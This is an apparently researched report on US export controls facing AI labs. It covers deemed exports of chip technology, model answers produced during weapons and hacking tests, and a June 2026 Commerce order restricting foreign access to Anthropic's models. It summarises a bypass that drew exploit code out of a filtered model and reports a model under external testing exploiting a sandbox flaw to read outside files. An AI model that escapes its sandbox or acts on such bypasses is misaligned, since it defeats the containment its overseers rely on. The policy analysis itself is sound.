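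Some of a lab's code and know-how does appear on the list, because of what it is for:

- Entry 4E001 covers technology for developing "intrusion software", meaning certain tools for breaking into computers. It makes an exception for disclosing vulnerabilities and responding to cyber incidents. A team that builds hacking tools to test a model might need a licence for some foreign colleagues, while a team that reports the bugs it finds probably would not.
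- Encryption source code and technology have entries of their own, with their own exceptions. They are more likely to concern security engineers than model researchers.
- The list also covers software and technology for developing or producing advanced chips and the computers that contain them.

Entry 4E001 covers technology for the "use" of many controlled computers, but the Bureau of Industry and Security text excludes the use of those in entry 4A090, which contain advanced AI chips. This exclusion is especially important for people who run large training jobs. It suggests that knowing how to keep thousands of these chips working together for months, which is among the scarcest skills in the industry, is not controlled merely because the computers are.

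### Chip designers and suppliers' documents

Not every foreign chip designer at an AI lab needs a licence, even though export law has regulated semiconductor technology for far longer than it has regulated weights.

The best-known controls are those on advanced AI chips, which BIS introduced in October 2022 and has tightened several times. They cover the chips and the technology for developing and producing them. Under the eCFR text, however, these licence requirements "do not apply to deemed exports or deemed reexports". A Chinese citizen can therefore work on the design of an advanced AI processor in California without a licence under this control, but emailing the design to that engineer while the engineer is visiting Shanghai would require one.

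The exemption lifts only the regional-stability controls in its own part of the regulations. A compliance officer also has to check the separate national-security controls in older entries, such as 3E002, which covers technology for developing and producing certain microprocessor cores. Depending on the design and the engineer's country, a lab may need a licence under such an entry even though the engineer is exempt from the AI-chip control.

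The clearest requirement concerns gate-all-around transistors, in which the part that switches the current surrounds the channel on every side. This design lets manufacturers make transistors smaller and more efficient. In September 2024, BIS added a control under entry 3E905 on technology for developing or producing chips that use it. Most foreign employees are exempt, except those whose most recent citizenship or permanent residency is in one of two country groups that include China and Russia. A general licence authorises some releases to these employees under its own conditions, but a lab can't assume that it covers a new hire.

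The date of hiring can matter for other technologies in the same set of controls, such as the masks used to print the finest circuits. An employee from China who already worked for the company on 6 September 2024 can keep seeing this technology, including future versions, but one who joined a month later may need a licence to see the same documents. Gate-all-around technology is an exception, because the clause that protects existing staff excludes people from these countries.

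These rules can apply to a lab that has no factory. The lab's processor designers work from the manufacturer's documents about its manufacturing process, and some of those documents may contain gate-all-around technology. If a manager in California shows such a document to a Chinese citizen on an H-1B visa, the lab makes the deemed export, even though a supplier wrote the document. A colleague who works only on the processor's overall architecture may never need to see it.

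Some hardware roles therefore carry more certain legal exposure than model research. When a Chinese citizen reads a manufacturer's gate-all-around documents, a specific export-control entry applies, and BIS enforces it. Usually no entry applies when a Chinese citizen designs the training run for the lab's next model. An entry does cover opening the finished weights, but BIS does not enforce it, and it exempts permanent staff anyway.

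### Where legal control and strategic value diverge

How strictly the law controls an item is a poor guide to how much damage its theft would do. Weights and training methods would be worth the most to a rival developer, but BIS enforces no control-list entry written for either. The documents with the firmest licence requirement would be very useful to a Chinese chipmaker but are of little use to anyone without a semiconductor factory.

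This is probably partly because a regulator can describe a transistor structure precisely and expect the description to hold for years. A useful training method may be a few lines of code, unknown outside the lab and superseded within months. BIS would struggle to write a list entry for it without also covering ordinary research.

Answers from an unreleased model are even harder to classify under export law. Mayer Brown notes that Commerce had consistently treated remote access to software as outside export controls if no technology or source code was transferred, until the order to Anthropic departed from that view. The table shows how the rules apply to items an employee might see in an American office, leaving aside company-specific orders, embargoes and restricted parties.

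| Asset | Legal status today | Licence to share with a foreign colleague? | Value to a rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published weights | Outside the EAR | No | None beyond what anyone can download |
| Closed weights above the threshold | In entry 4E091, which BIS does not enforce | No for most permanent staff; the unenforced text requires one for many interns and short-term contractors | Very high, and immediate |
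| Closed weights exempt from 4E091 | Covered by the EAR, usually without a specific entry | Usually no | Varies; can be high for a specialised model |
| Unpublished training code and research notes | Covered by the EAR, usually as EAR99 | Usually no | High for a developer with its own chips |
| Technology for developing intrusion software | In entry 4E001, with exceptions for defensive work | Possibly, depending on the person's country | High for an attacker |
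| Advanced AI chip designs | On the control list, but the AI-chip control exempts deemed exports | Not under that control; possibly under older national-security entries | High with access to a capable factory |
| Gate-all-around chip technology | In entry 3E905 | Yes for people from China, Russia and certain other countries, unless a general licence applies; otherwise usually no | High for a chipmaker, low for most AI developers |

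## Testing an unreleased model for weapons and hacking ability

Before releasing a model, the leading labs test whether it could help someone build a weapon of mass destruction or break into computers. Testers ask it for dangerous information, often using a version that the lab has changed so that it rarely refuses. If a tester is a foreign person, showing them the model's answer may count as an export.

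The January 2025 rule's exemption for permanent staff covers only the weights, not a model's output. If a model wrote a paragraph of controlled biological know-how, the lab might therefore need a licence before a Chinese citizen on its permanent staff could read it.

### What happens in a test

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, describes a recent round of testing. Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards. Fable is on general sale and blocks risky requests in biology and hacking, while Mythos answers more of them and is available only to vetted customers. For much of the biological and chemical testing, Anthropic instead gave testers a "helpful-only" snapshot, a copy from an earlier stage of training without the safeguards that make the model refuse, though it still refused occasionally. With those safeguards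 in place, the lab could mistake a refusal for a lack of knowledge and underestimate the model's capabilities.

Anthropic itself regards such versions as dangerous. In June it wrote that without safeguards the previous model, Mythos 5, "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning groups that already have money and skilled people. Staff may also have access to a model for weeks or months before its release. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its public launch. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, and then released it only to a small set of cybersecurity partners.

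Anthropic worked with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the contractors Deloitte and Signature Science to develop two long automated tests that cover the whole process of obtaining a virus. Mythos 5.1 scored 0.81 and 0.87 on them, and Anthropic treats any score above 0.80 as notable. The model also scored 0.58 on a multiple-choice virology test with images, on which human experts averaged 0.22.

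Other tests need people to read the answers. Specialists in virology, biosecurity and chemical and biological defence worked with the model on catastrophic scenarios. They then rated how much it had helped, from 0 to 4, and how feasible the result was, from 0 to 3. The biologists' median rating for help was 2, the score for saving an expert meaningful time. Two chemists found the model comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it 0. Nobody gave it a 4, which was for insights that few experts in the world could offer.

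A testing session leaves behind prompts, answers, ratings and a written report. Evaluators also record how easily they got around the safeguards, according to *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025).

OpenAI rates a model's hacking ability as "Critical" if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help. A successful hacking test may leave a working attack in the log that a thief could use until the software's maker fixes the flaw. This can make the log more immediately dangerous than stolen biological answers, which still require a laboratory and practical skill to use.

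### The case for treating answers as exports

Joe Khawam and Tim Schnabel of the Law Reform Institute, a legal policy group, argue in Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* that existing law covers some of these answers. They base this on the legal definitions, which depend on the information's content and not on whether a person or a machine wrote it. The ITAR defines "technical data" as information required to design, produce or operate a defence article, and the EAR defines "technology" similarly.

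Under the EAR, the exporter is whoever in the United States has the authority to control the sending. The user is the recipient, so for a closed model the best candidate for exporter is the company that built it and granted access. Civil liability is strict, so the company is not automatically excused if a user tricks the model into answering. By the same reasoning, a lab is the exporter when one of its foreign employees gets export-controlled information from the model.

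The Law Reform Institute tested public models from four leading American developers, with help from a specialist who used to classify items for the State Department. Every model produced information that would probably count as ITAR technical data in at least one category of defence article. The testers asked directly and did not try to bypass safeguards. But they meant the exercise as a proof of concept and did not build anything to check the answers.

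The argument is more persuasive about a model's outputs than about access to the model. Writing in Lawfare, Khawam and Schnabel accept that the EAR's definition of technology arguably covers outputs, but find it "far from clear" that using a model remotely is an export. Letting someone type questions into a model may release nothing, but one of the answers may still contain controlled know-how. When they wrote, neither BIS nor the State Department's licensing office had given authoritative guidance on outputs.

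### One evaluator's session

Suppose Anna, a British virologist on a work visa, spends a day testing an unreleased model in San Francisco. In the morning, her team leader explains which steps in producing a known agent amateurs usually fail at, and shows her the questions from the last round of testing. If the briefing includes unpublished production know-how, a release could occur during it, before anyone has started the model.

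Anna then writes her own questions. Writing down what she already knows is not an export, because she receives nothing, and telling an American colleague is not an export either. But sending a question that contains controlled details to a French colleague across the room could be a release to France.

If the model answers by quoting a journal article it found online, Anna has received nothing controlled. If it works out a step that no public source contains, Khawam and Schnabel would say the lab may have just made an export to the United Kingdom, even though no employee has told Anna anything.

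To grade the answer, Anna opens the scoring guide. The guide's legal status is clearer than the model's. A specialist wrote it and the lab keeps it confidential, so if it contains controlled know-how, showing it to Anna is an ordinary deemed export, regardless of how the law treats AI outputs.

She discusses a surprising answer with another tester. If both are foreign persons, either could be making an oral release to the other. She later saves her report to a shared folder. Every foreign person who opens it, including the engineer who uses the worst answers to improve the filters, may receive a further export.

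Because Anna is British, much of this is manageable under the EAR. They allow certain biological technologies to be shared without a licence with members of the Australia Group, whose 43 participants, including Britain, cooperate against chemical and biological proliferation. The ITAR are much stricter. They exempt some transfers to Britain, Canada and Australia, but Bloomfield and colleagues point out that the exemptions don't cover controlled information about biological agents. If an answer concerns an agent modified for military use, the lab needs the State Department's authorisation to share it even with Anna.

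### Whether public information is a defence

Models learn largely from public text, and both sets of rules exclude public information, so the argument fails for a large share of answers. Khawam and Schnabel correctly reply that an answer to one user is not itself a publication, but this matters little if a journal has already published the same information.

A model can combine scattered findings into a usable procedure, or extend them, and the result may never have been published. The ITAR exclusion for public information is narrower than the EAR one. It depends on listed channels, such as bookshops, public libraries and university research that scientists ordinarily publish, so a document on an open website may qualify as public under the EAR but not under ITAR.

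The rating scale that Anthropic gave its experts happens to roughly track the legal distinction between public and non-public information. A 0 means nothing useful beyond textbooks or a simple web search, a 1 means a rudimentary synthesis of the published record, and a 2 means specific, actionable information that fills gaps in neighbouring fields. An answer rated 0 is almost certainly public. The lab can be less sure about a 2 or a 3, although even these answers may be public, since a model can save an expert time by finding an obscure paper. The defence that information is already public is therefore weakest for the high-scoring answers, which are the ones the tests are meant to find.

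### Classifying an answer in advance

Nobody can classify a model's answer before the model writes it. Even then, according to Just Security, a specialist may need hours to compare the technical details with the regulations, and must also know the reader's nationality and whether the information is already public.

A model's errors make it harder to decide whether its answers are export-controlled, a problem that seldom arises with ordinary documents. Testers of Mythos 5.1 reported scaling errors of a factor of ten or more, and yield and dose figures that turned out to be guesses. The regulations cover information "necessary" for making a controlled item, and a wrong figure is unlikely to qualify. Whether a confident answer is controlled may therefore depend on whether it would work, which a lab cannot safely test. Reading the answer may not settle the question either, since the chemists'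 ratings ranged from useless to expert.

A lab can, however, classify the test by what it is meant to elicit. A team that sets out to obtain production know-how for agents on the control list has good reason to expect the model to produce some. The lab can therefore decide beforehand to log the session and exclude certain staff, without having to predict the model's answers.

A lab can also test a model's skill on safer subjects, and labs often use harmless organisms or defensive problems. For its newest model, Mythos 5.2, Anthropic set teams one task on viruses that infect bacteria and another on rare earths. In the first, 13 of 16 participants said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model, as did 14 of 16 in the second, according to system card passages in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Yet no submission had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.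 Foreign specialists can probably join exercises like these with less legal risk.

Mowshowitz, an independent commentator on AI, doubts that testing with substitutes would give advance warning of a real jump in a model's ability. A lab that wants to know whether its model can help with a particular weapon may eventually have to ask it about that weapon.

### Nuclear tests

Nuclear weapons come under an older and stricter law, the Atomic Energy Act of 1954. It defines "Restricted Data" as all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, on the production of special nuclear material such as plutonium and enriched uranium, and on the use of that material to produce energy, unless the government has declassified it. Lawyers call such data "born secret" because it counts as classified from the moment anyone produces it, even outside government. Read literally, the definition would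 also cover such data in a model's answer.

The closest case is from 1979, when the US government obtained a court order to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, although the author said he had pieced it together from unclassified sources. The government dropped the case after similar information appeared elsewhere, so no appeals court decided whether the law can apply to knowledge that a private person assembles from public material. A model that combined open documents into a weapon design would raise the same question.

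Access to Restricted Data requires a government clearance and a need to know, so whether someone is a foreign person matters little. An American evaluator without a clearance has no more right to see the data than Anna does. A permanent resident, whom export law treats like a citizen, normally cannot get the clearance. Unclassified know-how about reactors and nuclear fuel falls under separate Energy Department rules, Part 810, which do treat disclosure to a foreign person in the United States as an export.

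Anthropic has left nuclear testing largely to the government. In its May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4, the company wrote that it ran no nuclear tests itself and had worked since February 2024 with the National Nuclear Security Administration, the part of the Energy Department that maintains the American nuclear stockpile. The agency evaluated the models and shared only high-level measurements and guidance with Anthropic. In August 2025, Anthropic and the agency announced a filter they had developed together for nuclear conversations. Anthropic's September 2026 card has sections on chemical, biological and cyber tests but none on nuclear tests.

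Under this arrangement, few people at the lab, foreign or American, need to see the dangerous answers, but engineers must improve the safeguards without seeing exactly where they failed. The White House wants more such cooperation. According to Just Security, a June 2026 presidential memorandum directed the Energy Department, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to form partnerships with willing AI companies to secure their most advanced models.

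The table shows roughly what a lab would need before different people could read the same kinds of answers, if the information is controlled and not public.

| Reader in an American office | Biological know-how under the EAR | Weapons data under the ITAR | Nuclear Restricted Data |
|---|---|---|---|
| US citizen | No licence | No licence | Clearance |
| Permanent resident | No licence | No licence | Normally no access |
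| British citizen on a work visa | Often no licence | State Department authorisation | Normally no access |
| Chinese citizen on a work visa | Usually a BIS licence | State Department authorisation, with a policy of denial | Normally no access |

### Why the questions and scores are sensitive

The test materials would be worth protecting even if no export rule applied to them. A good question set shows which steps the lab's experts consider hardest, and the scoring guide contains the right answers. The results show where the model is reliable and which requests got past its safeguards. An attacker could use those requests against the released product, because Fable and Mythos share weights and a weakness in one may well exist in the other.

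Someone who steals the test log gets the model's answers without needing the model. A customer who wanted the same answers would have to find the right questions, get past the filters and work out which answers were wrong.

The value of stolen test materials depends on who takes them. A state weapons programme or a terrorist group would want the answers. A rival AI company would have little use for the answers, but could use the test to evaluate its own model honestly, or train the model on the questions and claim a high score. Once questions leak into training data, a good result may only mean that the model has seen them before, and the lab has to write new ones.

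This secrecy limits outside scrutiny. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) points out that publishing results lets outsiders check a company's safety claims and criticise its methods. Developers already share many details privately with bodies such as national AI safety institutes. Delaney and colleagues recommend describing measures against insiders in a confidential annex for regulators, because a public description could guide the insiders themselves. The Law Reform Institute similarly published its finding that every model it tested had produced probable ITAR data, but withheld the categories of weapon.

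### Evaluators from outside the lab

Anthropic ran most of its tests on Mythos 5.1 in-house. It also uses outside evaluators, who may test versions with the harmlessness training, without it, or both. The field is small, and the people who understand a particular virus or toxin best are often Canadian, British or from the European Union.

An outside evaluator with no access to the lab's own systems can still hold very sensitive records, because the model's answers can accumulate on the evaluator's computers even when the weights stay on the lab's servers. Those records are protected by whatever security the evaluator has. OpenAI has said it will give outside testers recommended security controls for higher-risk work. The model can also be a hazard to the host. During external testing of Mythos 5.1, a partner saw it exploit a flaw in its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it,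 and read files outside it. Anthropic rated the incident low severity.

The staff of the UK AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests models from several companies, are largely foreign persons in US law. When they work in London, an answer that reaches them is an ordinary export rather than a deemed one. Because Britain belongs to the Australia Group, many biological answers need no licence under the EAR. Licence exception GOV may cover others if the institute is working with the United States or an allied government on biodefence or counterproliferation and uses the information for official purposes. Neither route applies to ITAR data. Showing an answer to a colleague at the institute from a country outside the Australia Group could also be a deemed reexport and so need separate permission.

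Getting a licence takes longer than labs usually allow for testing. Bloomfield and colleagues report that an initial authorisation can take a month or more. Outside testers had about three weeks with GPT-5 before its release. Both agencies can issue multiyear authorisations for named recipients, which would suit a standing partner like the institute. These are much less useful when a lab discovers halfway through testing that it needs a specialist in an unusual toxin.

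American testers also have a legal worry. The EAR forbid US persons anywhere in the world from providing services that they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons. A citizen who gets a model to describe part of that work, so that the model can be fixed, might wonder whether this counts. Bloomfield and colleagues think it should not, but want BIS to confirm this. Restricting a test to citizens would therefore solve the deemed-export problem but leave some legal uncertainty.

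In an October 2025 letter to the White House, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, Lehane (2025), proposed that BIS and the State Department either authorise exports and deemed exports for safety testing with "vetted personnel" or confirm that no authorisation is necessary. Bloomfield and colleagues propose narrower exceptions, limited to approved organisations and to foreign specialists from low-risk countries, with screening, audits and a duty to keep evaluation records for the government.

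The narrower version is easier to defend, because a general authorisation would let labs decide for themselves whom they had vetted well enough. But the narrower version would do little for Chinese nationals, who would presumably not qualify. The duty to keep records also creates a security risk, because every lab and contractor that used the exception would have to store, perhaps for years, the answers a thief would most want.

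## The June 2026 order that cut foreign nationals off from Anthropic's models

On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence before giving any foreign person access to its two newest models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department treated any use of these models as an export, whatever they answered. This went much further than the question lawyers had been debating, which was whether a particular answer from a model could be an export. The requirement applied equally to a customer in Paris and to a foreign engineer in San Francisco who had helped build the models. In response, Anthropic switched off both models for all users.

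### Eighteen days of export controls

On Tuesday, 9 June, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the general public and the less restricted Mythos 5 only to a small group of partners who use it to find and fix security flaws.

The order arrived at 5:21 p.m. that Friday, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It was an "is-informed" letter, which lets the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) impose a licence requirement on a single company immediately, without first publishing a rule and inviting comments. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), explains that BIS had previously used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China.

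Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that the requirement would apply "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg story published by News Times, *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). *License to model* (2026), an account by the law firm HSF Kramer, also reports that the government gave the company a 90-minute deadline. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it "had no reliable way to verify nationality in real-time", so it could comply only by cutting off all users, including Americans.

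Lutnick sent a second letter on 26 June. According to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he waived the licence requirement for Mythos 5 for Anthropic's own foreign employees, and for a list of approved organisations and their foreign employees. He left the controls on Fable 5 in place. A foreign engineer at Anthropic could therefore use Mythos 5 again, but still needed a licence for Fable 5, the version with more safeguards.

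On 30 June, Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, including those on deemed exports, as Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* reports. Fable 5 became available again worldwide the next day. Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocks the technique behind the dispute in over 99 percent of cases, though it also flags harmless programming requests more often.

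As conditions of the withdrawal, Anthropic promised to look for and address security risks, to work with the government on standards for releasing models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick reserved the right to bring back the licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) objects that Lutnick set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal. The firm represented a customer that sued over the order, so it is hardly neutral, but its objection is sound because a lab cannot plan around a condition as vague as "should circumstances change".

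### The bypass that Amazon reported

The dispute began with Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon researchers had found prompts that bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to provide information about cyberattacks. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, raised the matter with senior officials on 11 June, according to media reports collected in Nolan's (2026) Fortune article *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*.

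Anthropic described the technique as asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Fable 5 found several vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same tasks to other models. Several less capable models found the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including Haiku 4.5, a small Anthropic model, and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese lab Moonshot AI.

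If those results are right, the order kept very little from China, because Chinese developers already offered a model that could do what Amazon had reported. Anthropic ran the comparison itself and had a lot of money at stake, but it named the models it tested, and Amazon and the government both had the report and could repeat the comparison. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting the company's position.

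Officials blamed Anthropic's response more than the bypass. David Sacks, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused the administration's request to fix the problem or withdraw the model. A senior official accused the company of "recklessness" (Lawrence, 2026, *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, Fox Business). Other officials told Politico that the order was a last resort after hours of asking Anthropic to cooperate.

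Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. A person familiar with the company told Fortune that nobody had warned it of a national security threat before the 90-minute deadline. The two accounts overlap more than they seem to, because several calls did take place and Amodei used them to argue that the bypass was minor. It seems the government asked for a fix and Anthropic disputed the need for one, though only the participants know how clearly anyone described the danger or threatened to act.

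The government may also have issued the order because it suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Semafor's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an unnamed person for this, but Albergotti could not establish which group it was, how it had gained access or how the White House knew. Anthropic said that officials had not mentioned Chinese access in their conversations about the order.

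Lutnick wrote that he feared the models would be diverted to military intelligence users in China, Russia and other countries of concern, according to *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a Reuters story in the Miami Herald. His fear was about future use and does not confirm that a Chinese group had already gained access.

### "Foreign national" or "foreign person"

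Anthropic said publicly that the order covered "any foreign national", and Semafor reported that only US citizens could keep access. Under either description, green-card holders would lose access. But Lutnick's own words were "any 'foreign person' wherever located".

Lutnick was using the definition of "foreign person" in the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* confirms. The order therefore did not cover permanent residents or protected refugees, so a Chinese engineer at Anthropic with a green card could lawfully have kept using Mythos 5. Lutnick wrote "foreign national employees" in the second letter, but this made no legal difference because the EAR treat "foreign national" and "foreign person" as synonyms.

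A company that relied on the press coverage could have locked out permanent residents for no legal reason and might have exposed itself to a discrimination complaint.

Verifying nationality was also mainly a problem with customers. Anthropic knew little about the citizenship of someone who had signed up with an email address. It knew far more about its employees, because American employers must check that every new hire may work in the country and must state whether an export licence is required when they sponsor an H-1B worker. Anthropic could probably have sorted its staff correctly by nationality with a day or two's notice.

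### Staff in San Francisco and abroad

For two weeks, foreign employees needed a licence to use models that some of them had built. Rozenshtein warned that controlling the weights could shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem that worried the government. The letter's wider restriction on access created the same difficulty. Anthropic finished the new filter before the controls ended but has not published how its American and foreign staff divided the work.

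Employees also struggled to find out what was happening. Managers' explanations changed several times, according to New York Times reporting in NDTV's *US order on AI models leaves Anthropic workers confused*, and one worker asked in an internal message, "Does anyone know what to believe?" Some staff heard that foreign companies could have access to the models after all, and others heard of a serious security vulnerability.

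The order covered exports to "any destination worldwide" as well as to foreign persons. Taken literally, it would have stopped an American employee from using Fable 5 in a London office, since the model's answers would have crossed a border. A British colleague there would have needed a licence because of both location and nationality. Anthropic did not describe the effect on its overseas offices in either of its public statements.

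Other companies' foreign staff lost access too. Legion LegalTech, an American legal-technology firm and a client of Spencer Fane, had built its platform on Fable 5 and had employees in Canada. In Britain, the MP Al Carns said hospitals, companies and researchers had been using the model before it disappeared.

The order alarmed other labs because the government had considered restricting foreign staff before. The Information, as cited by Just Security, reported that administration officials had suggested barring foreign employees at American labs from frontier models, but dropped the idea from an executive order on 2 June after the industry objected. After the Anthropic letter, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told staff that the company had argued forcefully to the government for hiring the best people from anywhere, according to a third-hand account in The State of AI's *The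 AI Industry's Worst Fear Just Came True at Anthropic* (2026).

The evidence suggests that the letter was not an attempt to impose the rejected proposal by other means. Any export licence requirement that includes deemed exports covers foreign employees, whether or not officials have them in mind. Lutnick also released Anthropic's staff from the Mythos 5 requirement four days before he freed Fable 5 for the public, which he is unlikely to have done if the staff had been his main target. Still, the letter showed that the government could, within 90 minutes and without a new law, achieve much of what the proposal had sought.

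### The two legal grounds

Lutnick relied first on section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which gives BIS its powers. The section allows the Commerce Department to set interim controls on "emerging or foundational" technologies essential to national security. An export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used this power before.

His second ground was section 744.22(b) of the EAR, which lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence for particular exports because of an unacceptable risk that the item will reach a military intelligence service in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. The provision makes sense for a shipment that a front company might pass to Russian intelligence. Lutnick used it to require a licence for every foreign person in every country, which Mayer Brown calls "without precedent".

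He did not use the existing control-list entry for model weights, which the administration had declined to enforce since May 2025. That entry would have exempted Anthropic's permanent staff from its main licence requirement.

Under Secretary Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee that the bureau had not consulted other agencies through a formal review and that the law did not require one, S&P Global (2026) reported in July.

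### Whether using a model is an export

Lawyers called the order novel for two reasons. The first is that Lutnick named the models themselves, whereas the January 2025 rule controlled a model's weights. Weights can arguably count as "technology" because they are information that someone can copy and hand over. It is harder to say what information "the model" consists of beyond its weights and code, and Mayer Brown notes that Lutnick did not identify any item that the models were necessary to develop, produce or use.

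The second reason is that a customer who queries Fable 5 never receives its weights or code, and BIS had said in advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that such remote access to software is not an export. Companies had relied on these opinions ever since, and BIS still had them on its website when Lutnick signed the letter.

BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology alone is not a release, because it reveals nothing. The Harvard Law Review essay builds on this to answer an anticipated government argument that customers can obtain the technology behind a model by distilling it. The essay compares distillation to recovering readable source code from compiled object code, which is difficult but possible. The EAR still do not treat showing object code to a foreigner in the United States as a deemed export.

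The comparison is sound, because distillers copy selected skills without obtaining the weights and so recover less of the original than a programmer who reconstructs source code. The government's argument is also too broad. Customers can distil any model on sale, so by that argument every American AI company with foreign users would be exporting its models.

Rozenshtein considers the narrower theory that individual answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack, are the export. By itself, this theory would justify controls only on dangerous answers, and Lutnick did not mention answers. To ban all access on this basis, the government would have to show that Fable's filters were too weak to block those answers, which the two sides disputed.

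### The best case for the government

Anthropic's own description of the model makes the order look more reasonable. The company wrote that Mythos 5 is better than any other model at finding and exploiting software flaws, and that only the most skilled human experts can match it. Fable 5 is the same model behind filters. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it warned that someone would probably find a "universal" bypass, one that unlocks a wide range of blocked abilities. If that happened, anyone with an account could have many of the hacking abilities that Anthropic had reserved for selected partners.

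Officials learned of a bypass two days after the launch. They could not be sure within a day that it was minor, and the developer, which said it was, had a commercial reason to keep selling. If they wrongly waited, foreign intelligence services might use the model against American power grids or banks before anyone could stop them, whereas a mistaken order would leave customers without a product for a while. Even Mayer Brown, which doubts the legal theory, accepts that the fear of foreign military intelligence had a factual basis.

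A worldwide order can also be defended on practical grounds, because a ban limited to China and Russia would have been easy to evade. Chinese developers already reach American models through resellers and accounts registered elsewhere. The law that Lutnick chose may have been a poor fit, but he had few other ways to act the same day, because the executive order of 2 June had set up only a voluntary process.

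This argument supports taking Fable 5 offline until someone had checked the bypass, but it gives much less support to restricting access by nationality. An American criminal who knew the technique could have used it just as well, and under the letter Anthropic could lawfully have kept serving that person. The argument hardly applies to Anthropic's own engineers, because staff who can already work with an unfiltered model don't need to bypass a filter.

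### The lawsuit and the pending bill

Legion LegalTech sued in the federal court in Washington on 23 June (*Legion LegalTech, Corp. v. United States*). It asked the judge to vacate the order and signalled that it would seek an injunction against enforcing it (The Next Web, 2026). The company argued that it had a contractual right to use Fable 5 and that the order went beyond the Export Control Reform Act, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5 ban* (2026). It also argued that the model and its answers are "informational materials", which a separate law on emergency economic powers protects from certain controls.

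Legion dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. So the court never decided whether access to a model is an export. Commerce lifted the controls without conceding that it had lacked the power to impose them, and it could claim that power again over another model.

Congress could settle part of the question by passing the Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS explicit authority over remote access to items under the EAR. The House passed the bill in January 2026, and it was still pending at the end of June. Mayer Brown and Rozenshtein both treat the bill as a sign that BIS does not yet have this authority. It is some evidence of that, but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power that an agency may already hold, and one chamber's vote does not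 change the meaning of a 2018 statute.

Even if the bill became law, BIS would still have to show that what a customer accesses remotely is an item under the EAR. That should be easier to show for weights on a rented server than for a chat interface.

### One rule for customers and weights engineers

The order did not distinguish between people who could ask a model questions and people who could copy it. The table shows how the first two letters applied to five people, assuming Lutnick's theory of access was valid. "Licence" means Anthropic needed a licence before giving that person access.

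| Person | What they can reach | 12 June letter | 26 June letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| American customer who knows the bypass | Fable 5's answers, including some it should block | No licence | No licence |
| French customer in Paris | Fable 5's filtered answers | Licence | Licence |
| Anthropic billing engineer on an H-1B visa | Answers from both models | Licence | Licence for Fable 5 only |
| Anthropic infrastructure engineer on an H-1B visa | The weights behind both models | Licence | Licence for Fable 5 only |
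| Anthropic infrastructure engineer with a green card | The weights behind both models | No licence | No licence |

On 12 June, Lutnick shut out both the billing engineer and the infrastructure engineer on H-1B visas, and on 26 June he let both back in to Mythos 5. The billing engineer could do little more than a customer, but the infrastructure engineer could reach the file that would let a foreign intelligence service run the model without Anthropic. The new filter Anthropic built between those dates did not reduce that risk, because filters do not protect a copied file.

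The government could also have matched each remedy to its problem. It could have asked Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 for all customers until the company fixed the bypass, which would have dealt with misuse by Americans as well. The researchers repairing the filter could have kept working with their activity closely logged. If officials feared that someone would pass the model to China, they could have asked who could export the weights and whether one person could do it alone.

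The letter also appears not to have covered unreleased models, the ones a rival would most like to see early. Lutnick named Mythos 5 and Fable 5, and Anthropic said that access to all its other models would continue, so a foreign researcher barred from Fable 5 could apparently still work on an unreleased successor.

A control on weights alone would have fit the law better, since weights are the most plainly exportable part of a model. Rozenshtein notes that it would not affect ordinary users, but warns that it would make it much harder for American labs to hire foreign talent. The damage would depend on how the government wrote the rule. A licence requirement for every foreign employee whose work involves the weights could disrupt much of a lab's research, but one limited to those who can copy the raw file would affect far fewer people. Neither version would restrain an American or a green-card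 holder with the same administrator rights.

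## Engineers who copied files: the Google and xAI cases

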